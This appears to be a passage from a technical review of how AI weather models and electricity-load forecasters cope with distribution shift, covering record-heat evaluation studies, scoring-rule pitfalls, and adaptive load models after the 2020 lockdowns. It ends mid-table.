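The models in these three tests date from 2022 to 2024, and later models forecast better. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) describes a Google model that learns directly from weather-station observations as well as from analyses, and reports that it outperforms both its predecessor and the second version of ECMWF's AIFS ensemble on most measures. This result measures average skill in the present climate and doesn't show how a shift in climate would affect that skill.

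*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three probabilistic AI models with ECMWF's physical ensemble on 178 recent cyclones from years outside the models' training data. The best of the three, Google DeepMind's FGN, gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than the physical ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms scored in 2025. But FGN and GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, forecast peak winds that were too weak, and the physical ensemble's were closer to the actual peaks.

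Forecast winds may be too weak for a different reason than in the withholding experiment. ERA5 understates the strongest winds. FGN and this version of GenCast were trained further on ECMWF's operational analyses, in which cyclones are stronger, but Chalumeau and colleagues found that the models' intensities stayed close to ERA5's. A model's storms can therefore be too weak because its early training data understated strong storms, however many those data contained. In line with this, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents WeatherNext Cyclones, a global model trained partly on a dedicated cyclone database, and reports that it forecasts intensity better than specialised regional models. The system has run live since June 2025.

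Newer results on how AI models handle slow warming are mixed. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, found that their biases tend to be larger in the test period than in the training period, although some models generalise better than others. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) tested for the cold drift that Landsberg and Barnes had reported. It compared the yearly errors of GraphCast and FourCastNet 3 with those of ECMWF's physical model from 2010 onwards, and found no significant change after the training years ended. The comparison with a physical model is sound because it removes the effect of years that were hard to forecast for all models. However, the study measured root-mean-square error, which a bias of a few tenths of a degree hardly affects, and its stations cover only one region.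 The result therefore limits how much a drift could have increased forecast error in northern Norway, but does not rule one out.

Regular retraining is the obvious remedy, and it seems to help. *UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset* (2025) reports that versions of GraphCast trained on data up to 2020 do better in recent years than versions whose data stop in 2017, and warns users about "staleness". *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) describes a system that steers ECMWF's physical model towards AIFS forecasts. When the final stage of AIFS's training used analyses from 2016–2023 instead of 2016–2020, the system's skill improved by up to 10%, with the largest gains in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere. The longer period adds more recent years, but it also contains 60% more data, and the study notes that its results cannot separate the two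 effects. ECMWF's analysis method also changes over the years, so some of the gain may come from matching the current method rather than from following the climate. To isolate the effect of recency, researchers would have to train the same model on equal numbers of years with different end dates and score every version on the same later seasons.

A model can also adjust continuously, without full retraining. *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate* (2026) ran Aurora, a large pretrained weather model, through 54 years in chronological order, once with its parameters frozen and once with small corrections learned from its recent errors. The frozen model's errors were higher where the climate had shifted more, and the corrections helped most there.

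## Record-breaking heat: two studies with opposite verdicts

A record temperature lies outside the range of past data for its place and season, so it tests whether a model trained on the past can forecast something new. Two studies in 2026 ran this test over most of the world's land and reached opposite conclusions. In April, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that ECMWF's physical model beat five AI forecasts on record heat, cold and wind. In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues reported in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that two AI models beat ECMWF's ensemble on record heat.

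The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. The teams compared different kinds of forecast, and Zhang's team measured errors mainly on days that set heat records, which favours forecasts that tend to be too warm.

### Five AI forecasts against one physical run

Zhang and colleagues found the highest ERA5 temperature from 1979–2017 for each calendar month and each cell of a quarter-degree grid. Most of the models they tested were trained on those years. They counted any later temperature above that maximum as a heat record. They did not update the maximum after new records in 2018 or 2019, because a model does not learn from new data unless it is retrained.

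For 2020 this gave 162,751 heat records over land outside Antarctica, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Heat records made up less than one in a thousand of that year's cases, so they barely affect a model's average error. There were far fewer independent heat events than records, because one heatwave can set records in hundreds of neighbouring cells.

The physical forecast was HRES, a single run of ECMWF's model on a grid of about 9 km. The AI forecasts came from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and from operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which start from ECMWF's real-time analysis instead of ERA5. Over all land cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times. In the record-breaking cases, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The result was the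 same in 2018 and in different seasons and climate zones.

The AI models mostly underestimated hot records, and their error grew almost linearly with the margin by which a temperature exceeded the old record. HRES's error grew much less. The AI models also forecast too few records. Zhang and colleagues compare this behavior to a soft cap near the highest value in the training data, and conclude that current AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

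They knew that choosing days by their outcome can favour forecasts with too many extremes, so they also ran a check in which they chose days by the forecast. They kept only the cases in which HRES and operational GraphCast both predicted a value above the record, whether or not the record was broken. HRES again had the smaller error. But this set is much smaller, and it leaves out every case in which HRES alone predicted a record. If many of those were false alarms, the check excludes most of the errors HRES made by forecasting too much heat.

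Another of their results is harder to explain away. They plotted precision, the share of predicted records that came true, against recall, the share of actual records that the model predicted. They traced each curve by shifting a model's forecasts up or down by a multiple of their standard deviation, which partly corrects a model that is too cautious. HRES still had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall. However, they checked HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis and GraphCast against ERA5, and the choice of dataset affects the ranking.

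### Two AI ensembles against ECMWF's ensemble

Wessel and colleagues compared the AI ensemble models WeatherNext 2 (Google's FGN model) and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) with ECMWF's 50-member physical ensemble. The comparison covered all of 2022 and lead times up to five days. They also tested a statistically corrected version of the physical ensemble. Using forecasts from 2018 and 2019, they fitted a normal distribution at each grid cell, with a mean that depends on the ensemble mean and the time of year, and a variance that depends on the ensemble's variance. Weather services routinely apply corrections of this kind, so the corrected ensemble is closer than the raw ensemble to what the public receives.

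Wessel's team also defined records against ERA5 for 1979–2017, but separately for each hour of the day, so an unusually warm night can be a record too. The skill scores in the table use the raw ensemble as the reference forecast. The first three rows are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers all lead times.

| | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen | Corrected ensemble | Raw ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
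| Skill on all temperatures (CRPS) | 25% | 17% | 14% | 0 |
| Skill on whether a record falls (Brier score) | 24% | 21% | 14% | 0 |
| Observed records divided by forecast records | 0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Records above every ensemble member | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |

The third row is one half of a property called tail calibration, which Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, introduced because a forecast can be calibrated over all days and still be unreliable about extremes. With F as in the CRPS and Y for the outcome, a forecaster is tail calibrated at a threshold t if two conditions hold:

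P(Y > t) = average of 1 − F(t)

(F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)) is uniform between 0 and 1 on the days when Y > t

The first condition concerns how often outcomes exceed the threshold, and the second how far they exceed it. Suppose the record is 38 °C, and the forecast gives a 10% chance of exceeding 38 °C and a 2% chance of exceeding 40 °C. If the record is broken, the forecast chance of exceeding 40 °C is 2%/10% = 20%, so a day that reaches exactly 40 °C gets the value 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 in the second condition. If most record days had values near 1, the forecasts would underestimate how extreme records are, even if they predicted the right number of records.

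Allen's team define tail calibration in the limit of ever higher thresholds. The simpler version used here, with a fixed threshold, comes from Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*. They tested three types of model for wind speeds in the United Kingdom, from simple to very flexible, and none was tail calibrated. Training the models for tail calibration made their forecasts of ordinary winds less reliable. Tail calibration has to be checked separately even when a model scores well because, as Allen and colleagues explain, no proper score can distinguish the true distribution from every forecast with the wrong tail.

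On record heat, both AI ensembles came close to meeting the two conditions. The raw ensemble's probabilities added up to only about two thirds of the number of records that occurred, while the corrected ensemble forecast too many.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence than the others. It counts only days on which a record fell, so a forecaster can improve this score by making the ensemble hotter or wider. The corrected ensemble matches the best AI model on this row even though it overstates how often records fall. Much of the raw ensemble's failure therefore came from a bias that a simple correction could remove. Both AI models still beat the corrected ensemble on the Brier score, which covers every day.

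During the July 2022 heatwave, for example, London's temperature passed its 1979–2017 record on 19 July. In forecasts issued 36 and 12 hours earlier, every member of ECMWF's ensemble predicted a temperature lower than the one observed, but WeatherGen gave substantial probability to temperatures near that level.

### What a single number stands for

Each model in the April study forecasts a single temperature for each place and time. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that a forecaster cannot choose that temperature well without knowing either the penalty for errors or which property of the forecast distribution to report. The best choice is the mean of the distribution under squared error, the median under absolute error, and a quantile under the pinball score.

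*Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by simulating 10,000 outcomes from a skewed distribution that depends on a known weather state. Its three forecasts all use the same information. Lower numbers are better.

| Forecast | Root-mean-square error | Mean absolute error | Pinball score at 90% | Potential CRPS |
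|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90% quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

Each forecast does best on the score that matches its target. The quantile forecast scores very poorly on the first two measures, though its forecaster knows as much as the others. The last column shows a measure, described below, that removes the difference in target.

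Developers usually train single-valued AI weather models to minimise squared or absolute error, so these models forecast something close to a mean or a median. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, starting from ECMWF's best estimate of current conditions. Suppose a heatwave is equally likely to reach a city, bringing 40 °C, or miss it, leaving 34 °C. The mean forecast is 37 °C, which will not occur, whereas a single HRES run gives either 34 °C or 40 °C.

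Over many days, means vary less than real temperatures. If the record in that city is 39 °C, a perfect forecaster of the mean predicts no record on such days, even though half of them set one. Judging the forecaster by how many records it predicts would therefore penalize it for doing exactly what its developers asked for. Wessel's team argue that many of the weaknesses reported for AI models arise this way.

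### Choosing days by their outcome

HRES's smaller errors on record days need a further explanation. Suppose the temperature is normally distributed around the forecast with a standard deviation of 2 K. The forecast's root-mean-square error is then 2 K over all days, but about 4.8 K over the roughly 2.3% of days when the temperature is at least 4 K above the forecast.

If the forecaster adds 2 K to every forecast, the error on the selected days falls from 4.8 to 2.8 K, but the error over all days rises from 2.0 to 2.8 K because the bias adds to the random error (√(2² + 2²) = 2.8). Adding 4.7 K would cut the error on the selected days to 0.7 K and raise the overall error to 5.1 K. An evaluator who looked only at the selected days would choose the forecast with the largest overall error of the three.

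*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gave this problem its name. If people judge forecasters only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a worthwhile strategy. In the paper's simulation, an "extremist" adds a large constant to a perfect forecast. The extremist's mean squared error over all cases is 6.96, against 0.67 for the perfect forecast, but on the top 5% of outcomes the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. The paper cites the L'Aquila earthquake as a case where the public paid attention to forecasts only after a disaster. An Italian court convicted scientists in 2012 for not warning of the earthquake, and higher courts later acquitted them.

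Choosing days by the forecast avoids the problem. Among all days on which a calibrated forecaster forecast a mean of 35 °C, the outcomes average 35 °C, and a forecaster who adds 2 K does worse.

The example also casts doubt on the soft cap, because the error of the ideal forecast of the mean grows almost linearly with the margin even though that forecast has no upper limit. It is too low by an average of 4.7 K on days at least 4 K above the forecast, and by 6.6 K on days at least 6 K above it. Zhang's team also state that the developers of operational GraphCast fine-tuned it on analyses from 2016–2021. That period includes the test year, 2020, yet the model did worse than HRES on that year's records. Its training data may still contain too few examples of such heat, but damping towards the mean explains its errors more simply.

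The difference in targets does not explain everything. If HRES were a random draw from the distribution in the example, independent of the outcome, its error on the selected days would be 5.2 K, worse than the mean's 4.8 K. Random scatter produces more predicted records, but not on the right days. HRES must have been warmer than the AI forecasts on the record days in particular, either because it had better information about them or because it ran too hot in hot weather. Wessel's team found that HRES was above the mean of ECMWF's ensemble on more than 80% of records, whereas an ordinary member of a well-built ensemble would be above it about half the time.

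### Misses and false alarms on the same cases

Zhang then joined a group that had reached a different conclusion. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora for 2022. All four models started from the same ECMWF analysis, and the group checked their forecasts against that analysis. The table covers heat records and combines lead times from one to ten days.

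| | Records missed | Predicted records that were false alarms | Predicted records divided by observed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

For every 1,000 heat records, HRES predicted 531 and gave 990 false alarms, while Aurora predicted 268 and gave 112 false alarms. HRES has 263 fewer misses but 878 more false alarms, so it is the better choice for users to whom a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true of a hospital but not of a company that shuts a plant at every warning. This assumes that users act only when the forecast exceeds the record. A user who knew that Aurora predicts too few records could also act when its forecast is a degree or two below the record.

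In 2022, HRES predicted about 50% more heat records than occurred, while the probabilities from ECMWF's raw ensemble added up to about a third fewer than occurred. The two groups defined records slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. These figures support the suspicion that HRES predicts too many heat records. They also show that Wessel's team changed the physical forecast used for comparison as well as the AI models.

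The ranking of the four models depended on the score. When Biegert and colleagues measured squared error only on observed records, HRES was generally best for heat, cold and wind, as in the April study. They then used a threshold-weighted squared error, which Taggart proposed in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021). This score keeps only the part of the ordinary squared error that concerns values above a threshold, and it covers all days, so false alarms count. By this score, HRES was the worst of the four at longer lead times and Aurora was generally the best.

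This second score is also slanted, because it penalizes false alarms more than missed records. It does this because it still rewards forecasts of the mean, which the AI models also learn to produce. If a forecast is 1 K above the record and the outcome is 1 K below it, the penalty is 3, but if the forecast is 1 K below and the outcome is 1 K above, the penalty is only 1. False alarms made up 86% of HRES's total penalty on heat records. The score is therefore a fair test of a mean forecast, but it doesn't measure how useful a forecast is for warnings.

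Biegert's group also separated miscalibration from discrimination, the ability to tell cases with extreme outcomes from the rest. Discrimination was similar for all the models, though Pangu-Weather was somewhat worse. Neither the physical models nor the AI models were clearly better at identifying when records would fall. The models differed widely in miscalibration, which a forecaster can in principle correct.

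### Scoring the tail without selecting days

With probability forecasts there is a cleaner way to concentrate on extremes. The threshold-weighted CRPS uses the same integral as the CRPS but starts it at a threshold t:

twCRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx, over x from t upwards

An equivalent method is to raise any forecast value or outcome below the threshold t to t, then compute the ordinary CRPS. For example, if an ensemble has members at 20 and 24 degrees and the threshold is 23, the members become 23 and 24. If the day reaches 25 degrees, the mean distance to the outcome is 1.5 and the deduction for spread is 0.25, so the score is 1.25. If the day reaches only 22 degrees, the outcome becomes 23 and the score is 0.25, a small penalty for the member that wrongly exceeded the threshold. Because every day is scored, the score remains proper, and forecasting too hot does not improve it on average.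 Using this score with records as the threshold, Wessel's team found that WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw ensemble by more than 20% three days ahead, about the same as for ordinary temperatures.

Single-valued forecasts have no distribution to put into this formula. The potential CRPS, which Gneiting and colleagues proposed, supplies one by giving every model the best possible correction. For a given place and lead time, the evaluator pairs each forecast with its outcome. A statistical procedure then replaces each forecast value with a probability distribution, choosing the distributions that give the lowest mean CRPS. The only constraint is that a higher forecast never receives a lower distribution. This lowest mean is the model's potential CRPS.

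The measure depends only on the order of the forecasts. Adding 2 K to all of them does not change the score, and the mean, median and quantile in the earlier simulation all score 3.52. The measure is therefore unaffected by differences in forecast target or by a consistent warm or cold bias, and compares only the information in the forecasts.

For 2020, Gneiting's team found that GraphCast had a better potential CRPS than HRES for surface pressure, temperature and wind at every lead time they tested, when both models used ECMWF's operational analysis. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, added a threshold to the measure. On a coarse grid, with ERA5 as the truth, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records of every type at every lead time. The later comparison for 2022, which used a finer grid and ECMWF's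 analysis as the truth, was less one-sided. HRES did best at short lead times, while Aurora and GraphCast did better on cold records further ahead. HRES loses its consistent advantage under the potential CRPS, but these results do not show that AI models are always better informed.

The procedure finds its corrections on the test data, after the outcomes are known, so it measures only potential performance. This limitation matters most for records, where the corrections rest on very few events. On the coarse grid, about a third of points had any heat record in 2020, and those points had about three record values each among 702 cases.

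A forecaster could not have applied the same corrections in advance either. The procedure builds its distributions only from outcomes in the data it is fitted to. If it is fitted to the years that define the record, it gives zero probability to any new record, and, as Biegert and colleagues point out, every model then gets the same score. Distribution shift is the obstacle, since the correction for record heat has to come from a period without such heat. An AI ensemble avoids this difficulty because it gives probabilities for temperatures above the old record without such a correction.

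### Which dataset counts as the truth

Most grid cells have no thermometer, so both studies checked forecasts mainly against an analysis, which is itself an estimate. ECMWF's operational analysis has a resolution of about 9 km and ERA5 about 31 km, and the two often disagree about extremes. For 2022, Wessel's team counted 795,818 heat records in the operational analysis and 622,799 in ERA5, but only 317,268 appeared in both. For 2020, Zhang's team counted 338,235 wind records in the operational analysis and 53,345 in ERA5.

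In Zhang's main comparison, the heat records came from ERA5, but HRES was scored against the operational analysis, which was slightly less extreme in those cases. This made the task a little easier for HRES. The team also ran a comparison that used the operational analysis both to define the records and to score all the models. HRES still had the smallest errors on records, so the mismatch does not explain their result.

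The choice matters more for the October study. Its main results use the operational analysis as the truth, and the developers of both AI models had fine-tuned them on it. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead, the AI models lost most of their lead. ECMWF's ensemble had a better Brier score than the AI models for records three days ahead, at midnight UTC, but a worse one twelve hours later. By contrast, in a test on 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the ensemble when scored against ERA5 but was the worst of the models when scored against the operational analysis.

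The AI models had apparently learned features specific to one dataset as well as the weather itself. Over mountains, for example, the operational analysis resolves temperature differences that ERA5 smooths out, so reproducing them improves a model's score against the operational analysis and worsens it against ERA5. The statistical correction of the physical ensemble can also learn such features. When the team refitted it to ERA5, the corrected ensemble beat both operational AI models on overall CRPS against ERA5. Gneiting's team had already found that the ranking of HRES against AI models for temperature depended on the choice of analysis.

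Weather stations provide a more independent check because neither AI model trained directly on their readings, although both analyses use them. Wessel's team compared the forecasts with readings from 5,778 stations and defined records from each station's history. The table gives Brier skill on records relative to the raw physical ensemble.

| Lead time | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen |
|---|---|---|
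| 72 hours (midnight UTC) | 10% | 7% |
| 84 hours (noon UTC) | 19% | 16% |

The AI models keep their advantage when scored against station readings, which is the best evidence for the October verdict. At 72 hours, however, the advantage is less than half as large as it is against the operational analysis. Both AI ensembles also missed many station records, with 50–52% of the records hotter than every member's forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physical ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable because a forecast covers a whole grid cell, while a station reading comes from one thermometer.

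The team also tried a corrected Brier score, which treats the disagreement between ERA5 and the operational analysis as random observation error. Under this correction, the AI models scored better whichever dataset the team used as the truth. This supports the station result only modestly, because the corrected score is no longer proper.

### Limits of both studies

Zhang's team expected probabilistic AI models to struggle with records too, because they learn from the same historical data. Wessel's results contradict that expectation for heat in 2022, but they do not overturn the April findings for cold and wind, since near-surface temperature was the only variable in the main analysis. Temperature is one of the easier variables for such a test because it varies smoothly from place to place and provides many cases. Chalumeau and colleagues found that both AI models forecast cyclone winds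 that were too weak, so success with heat may not carry over.

ECMWF has also since refined the grid of its ensemble, the physical model in the comparison. The 2022 version was clearly too cold on record days. Most of the evidence comes from single years, so one unusual season can shift a region's results. Over Australia, for instance, WeatherGen had almost no advantage on records.

Neither study shows how far AI models can extrapolate. London's record heat is ordinary in southern Spain, so a model may have learned it there, much as the models in the cyclone and Dubai experiments seem to have learned from storms in other regions. A temperature that breaks the 1979–2017 record may also be lower than one reached in 2018–2021, and a model fine-tuned on recent analyses could have been trained on that higher value. Wessel's team say their results do not rule out limits beyond the training data.

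A more direct test would sort the AI ensembles' forecasts by how much probability they gave to temperatures well above any in their training data, either for the same place or for similar climates elsewhere, and then check whether those temperatures occurred as often as forecast. Because this selects cases by the forecast, it would not reward a model for forecasting temperatures that are too high. It would need many years of forecasts, since temperatures that far above the training data are rare even in a warming climate.

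## Electricity demand after the 2020 lockdowns

During the lockdowns of spring 2020, unlike during record heat, the weather and the calendar were ordinary, but people used electricity differently. For a load model built on temperature, hour and day of the week, this was a sudden concept shift.

### Lower demand and larger errors

According to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2020* (2020), full lockdowns cut daily electricity demand by at least 15% in France, India, Spain and the United Kingdom, and by over 25% in Italy, after correction for the weather. Demand fell much less in some other places. *Power and the Pandemic* (2020), which covers 58 countries and regions, puts the average daily drop from March to May at 15% in India but only 2% in Australia.

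The daily pattern of demand also changed. Narajewski and Ziel (2020), in *Changes in electricity demand pattern in Europe due to COVID-19 shutdowns*, compared demand in five European countries with a simulation of the same week without shutdowns. In Italy, France, Spain and Poland, the morning peak flattened but the evening peak remained. Load also began to rise later in the morning, probably because people slept longer. In Germany, little changed except the overall level of demand.

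In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) found that every day in France resembled a Saturday during lockdown. This explains why models kept forecasting too much load even when they had the previous day's load as an input. In a normal week, demand jumps from Sunday to Monday, and a model trained on normal weeks adds that jump, which was much smaller under lockdown. When the researchers adjusted the model to lockdown data, the coefficient linking Monday's load to Sunday's fell sharply.

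The lockdowns affected the accuracy of grid operators' forecasts unevenly. *Analyzing the Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Energy Demand* (2021) reports that the operator Terna's average error in northern Italy was roughly four times its normal level. The effect was milder in the United States. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations*, report that the average day-ahead error of seven American operators was 3.1% in April 2020, up from 2.6% a year earlier. The error of the Midcontinent operator, MISO, rose from 1.3% to 3.0%, while the New York operator's fell from 3.1% to 2.7%. By July the seven-operator average was slightly lower than in 2019.

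Comparing errors with those from a single earlier year can mislead if that year was unusual. *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) examined the distribution of hourly errors in the four weeks after New York's stay-at-home order and found that the errors had grown. In California, it found a smaller mean error than in 2019, whereas Ruan's team found a larger one. The paper suggests that 2019 may have been an unusual year there.

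How a month's forecast error ranks also depends on the unit. Brewer (2020), in *The Economic Costs of Forecasting Errors in the PJM Interconnection*, matched each hour of 2020 with an earlier hour of similar weather and estimated that load on PJM, a grid covering parts of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, had dropped by 10.6%. PJM's day-ahead error rose to about 3%. March 2020 was the fourth-worst month in six years as a percentage of load, but the 23rd worst of 76 in megawatt-hours. Demand is low in March, and the same error in megawatts is a larger percentage of a smaller load. If load falls by 10%, the same error becomes 11% larger as a percentage.

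New York's grid operator used outdated models to estimate how much demand had changed. NYISO (2020) took models fitted on data up to February 2020, ran them with the actual weather from the following months, and attributed the gap between actual load and this "backcast" to the pandemic and the economy. The gap would be an error in an operational forecast, but it can serve as an estimate of the change in demand, provided that the models' ordinary errors are much smaller.

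### The first weeks in France

Obst and colleagues tested several ways of adapting a model to the French lockdown. They started from a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up separate smooth effects of temperature, time of year, recent load and other inputs. The French power company EDF uses such models as its main forecasting tool. From September 2019 to mid-March 2020 the GAM's mean error was 1.4%. It rose to 4.8% in the first month of lockdown and was 3.1% over the next seven weeks. The best version with daily updating reduced the errors in those two periods to 2.7% and 1.6%.

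Updating could help little in the first days, when there was no French lockdown data to learn from. Italy had locked down a week earlier, so the team measured how the coefficients of an Italian model had shifted and applied the same shifts, scaled to French demand, to the French model. On 16 and 17 March, the adjusted model had a root-mean-square error of 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the unchanged GAM and 2,674 MW for the updating version. The correction soon became less accurate because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. Without further adjustment to French data, the model's error reached 6.1% in the later period, about twice that of the unchanged GAM.

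These tests used recorded temperatures in place of forecasts, which lowers every method's error but leaves the comparison between them fair.

### A contest ten months after the shock

A public competition on IEEE DataPort soon tested many more methods on the same data. *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) describes its design and results. Entrants forecast the hourly load of an unnamed city, where load averages about 1.1 gigawatts. They received load and weather data from March 2017 onward and could not use outside data. Each day they used load data up to 8 a.m. to forecast each hour of the next day, 16 to 40 hours ahead. They then received another day of data and forecast again, for 30 days in all. The organisers ranked them by mean absolute error.

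The contest ran in March and April 2021, but the days to forecast were 18 January to 16 February 2021. Entrants therefore had ten months of data from after demand collapsed in March 2020. The contest measured how well they had adapted to changed habits, but could not show who would have coped best in the first week of lockdown.

The benchmark was a form of persistence that repeated the load of the latest complete day of the same type (weekday, Saturday or Sunday). Thirty-seven teams entered the test period and 20 finished. Half of those 20 had a larger error than the benchmark. The errors below come from the leaderboard on the competition's page, Farrokhabadi's *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, and the skill is calculated from them.

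| Place | Mean absolute error (MW) | Skill against persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (de Vilmarest and Goude) | 10.84 | 30% |
| 2 (Peng) | 11.85 | 24% |
| 3 (Ziel) | 11.89 | 23% |
| 5 | 12.32 | 21% |
| 6 | 13.95 | 10% |
| 9 | 14.58 | 6% |
| 10 | 15.38 | 1% |
| Persistence | 15.52 | 0 |
| 20 | 66.89 | −331% |

Persistence did well partly because, by the contest month, recent days had become a better guide to the next day's load. De Vilmarest and Goude (2021), in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, fitted several models on data up to the end of 2019 and left them unchanged. The error of their autoregressive model, which forecasts from earlier loads alone, fell from 27.0 MW in January and February 2020, before the pandemic reached the city, to 14.6 MW in the contest month. The error of their linear model, which also uses the weather and the calendar, rose from 19.9 to 22.8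 MW as the relations learned before 2020 became less reliable.

### Updating a fitted model

De Vilmarest and Goude wanted a model that kept what it had learned about weather and the calendar from years of data but could adapt to later changes. They first used recent errors to correct the weather forecasts supplied with the data, which cut the average temperature error in 2020 from 3.0 to 1.7 °C. They then fitted ordinary models to the years before 2020, with a separate model for each hour of the day.

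Next they froze the complicated parts. In the GAM, for instance, they fixed the shape of each smooth effect and allowed only its size to vary. In a small neural network they fixed everything except the last layer. What remains is a weighted sum of fixed features x, with coefficients θ that may drift from day to day:

load = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + noise with variance σ²

θ today = θ yesterday + a random step with variance Q

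This is a state-space model, and the Kalman filter is the standard method for estimating its coefficients as new data arrive. With a single coefficient that represents the level of load (x = 1), and P as the variance of the current estimate, the daily update is

new θ = θ + K × (actual load − forecast load), where K = P/(P + σ²)

The gain K is the share of the latest error that goes into the next forecast. After each observation, P shrinks to P(1 − K) because the observation has reduced the uncertainty, then grows by Q because the coefficient may have moved again.

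Suppose σ² is 400, Q is 20 and P has settled at 100. The gain is 0.2, so after a forecast that was 50 MW too high, the next one starts 10 MW lower. If the forecaster knows that a lockdown has begun and raises P to 3,600, the gain becomes 0.9 and the same error lowers the next forecast by 45 MW. The gain then drops to 0.49 the next day and 0.35 the day after, and drifts back towards 0.2, so an error of the same size leads to smaller and smaller corrections.

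The difficult choice is Q, which sets how fast the coefficients may drift. The table gives the errors over the contest month, in MW, for some of the settings de Vilmarest and Goude tried. All of these results include a further correction based on the model's errors in the last 24 available hours.

| Coefficients | Autoregressive | Linear | GAM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed since the end of 2019 | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
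| Reset in March 2020, then no drift | 27.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Drift at a rate fitted before 2020 | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| Drift at a rate chosen on 2020 data | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Drift at a rate that is itself updated | 14.4 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |

Updating halved the error of the linear model and nearly halved that of the GAM. It barely changed the error of the autoregressive model, which already followed recent loads. The last row shows VIKING, which estimates the two variances along with the coefficients, so nobody has to specify a break in advance. Its error was close to that of the best setting for every model.

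Retraining a model from scratch every day was much less effective. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an error of 15.0 MW when the team retrained it daily on all the data so far, barely better than persistence. The three years of pre-lockdown data in its training set still outweighed the ten months of newer data.

### Weighting many models

A forecaster in January 2021 could not have known which row of that table would turn out best. De Vilmarest and Goude therefore combined their 28 versions, weighting each by its recent performance, and got an error of 10.9 MW, slightly below the 11.2 MW of the best single version.

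In the simplest scheme of this kind, model k has a total error Lₖ so far and receives the weight

wₖ = exp(−ηLₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−ηLⱼ)

where η sets how quickly the weights react. If two models have average errors of 12 and 15 MW over ten days, their totals differ by 30 MW, and with η = 0.05 the better one gets 82% of the weight.

The third-placed entry, described in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Short-Term Load Forecasting in IEEE DataPort Competition* (Ziel, 2022), relied mainly on such weighting. Ziel first estimated the effect of holidays and removed it from the load data, so that a quiet holiday would not distort the forecast for the following week. He then fitted four types of model, each on eight training windows from 28 to 1,123 days long, because short windows reflect recent habits while long ones cover enough years to estimate seasonal patterns. He chose which models to combine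 by searching for the best combination over the latest 60 days. The combination for 1 February had three linear models, two trained on about three years of data and one on under three months, along with a GAM trained on seven months and an exponential smoothing model. The combination was about 10% better than the best single model on the days used for the search, but only about 4% better on the contest days. Some drop in the advantage is normal when a forecaster selects models by their past scores.

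Unlike the simple scheme, Ziel's algorithm increases the weight of a model that would have pulled the combined forecast in the right direction, even if the model's own error is large. If the load is 1,000 MW and the combined forecast was 1,030 MW, a model that forecast 950 MW gains weight over one that forecast 1,040 MW, although its error was larger.

In their study of the French lockdown, Obst and colleagues added a deliberately crude model that treated every day as a Saturday. Its own error in the first month was 6.1%, the highest of all their models. Yet including it in the combined forecast cut the combined error from 3.0% to 2.5%, because it forecast too little load when nearly all the others forecast too much. In the later weeks, when the other models had adapted, it made the combined forecast very slightly worse.

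### When fast updating does harm

A filter cannot determine from one day's error whether demand has changed permanently. The table shows the trade-off for a forecaster who tracks the load level with a constant gain when daily noise has a standard deviation of 20 MW.

| Gain | Error left five updates after a lasting 100 MW drop | Typical error in stable times | Error carried into the day after a one-off 100 MW drop |
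|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33 MW | 21 MW | 20 MW |
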